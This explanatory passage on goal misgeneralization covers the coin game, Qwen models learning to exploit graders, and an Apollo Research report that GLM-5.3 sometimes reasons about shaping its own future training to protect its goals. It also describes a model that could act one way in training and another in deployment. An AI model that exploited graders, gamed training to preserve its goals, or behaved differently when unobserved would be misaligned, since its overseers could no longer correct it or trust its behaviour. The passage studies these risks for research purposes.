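Varied training situations help only if the agent encounters what varies. In the coin game, an agent that runs right will hit a randomly placed coin on more than half the levels, so it has many chances to learn that the coin matters. If the designers hid the coin in side passages that such an agent never enters, the levels would still vary, but the agent would never encounter the coin on them. EleutherAI researchers met the same limit when they wanted models to learn to exploit graders. Qwen models learned this very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for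 exploits.

A language model might even choose its behavior based on what it expects training to reinforce. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without any prompting, that training might reinforce what it does now. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but they warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad ones.

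A model that could tell training from ordinary use would have one policy for each, $\pi(y|x,\text{training})$ and $\pi(y|x,\text{use})$. Rewards in training apply only to the first. With enough coverage and correct labels, they can determine that policy almost completely and still leave the second unconstrained. In practice, the two policies share a network, so what the model learns in one setting usually carries over to the other. This happens because of the model's inductive bias, which also led one agent to look for coins all over the level and another to prefer a yellow gem to a red line.

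Training can narrow down the possible goals only if it includes situations where those goals lead to different behavior, and labels those situations correctly. In the coin game, including such situations in 2 percent of the levels helped considerably. For a model that behaves differently when it recognizes training, the useful situations would be training situations that it mistakes for ordinary use.
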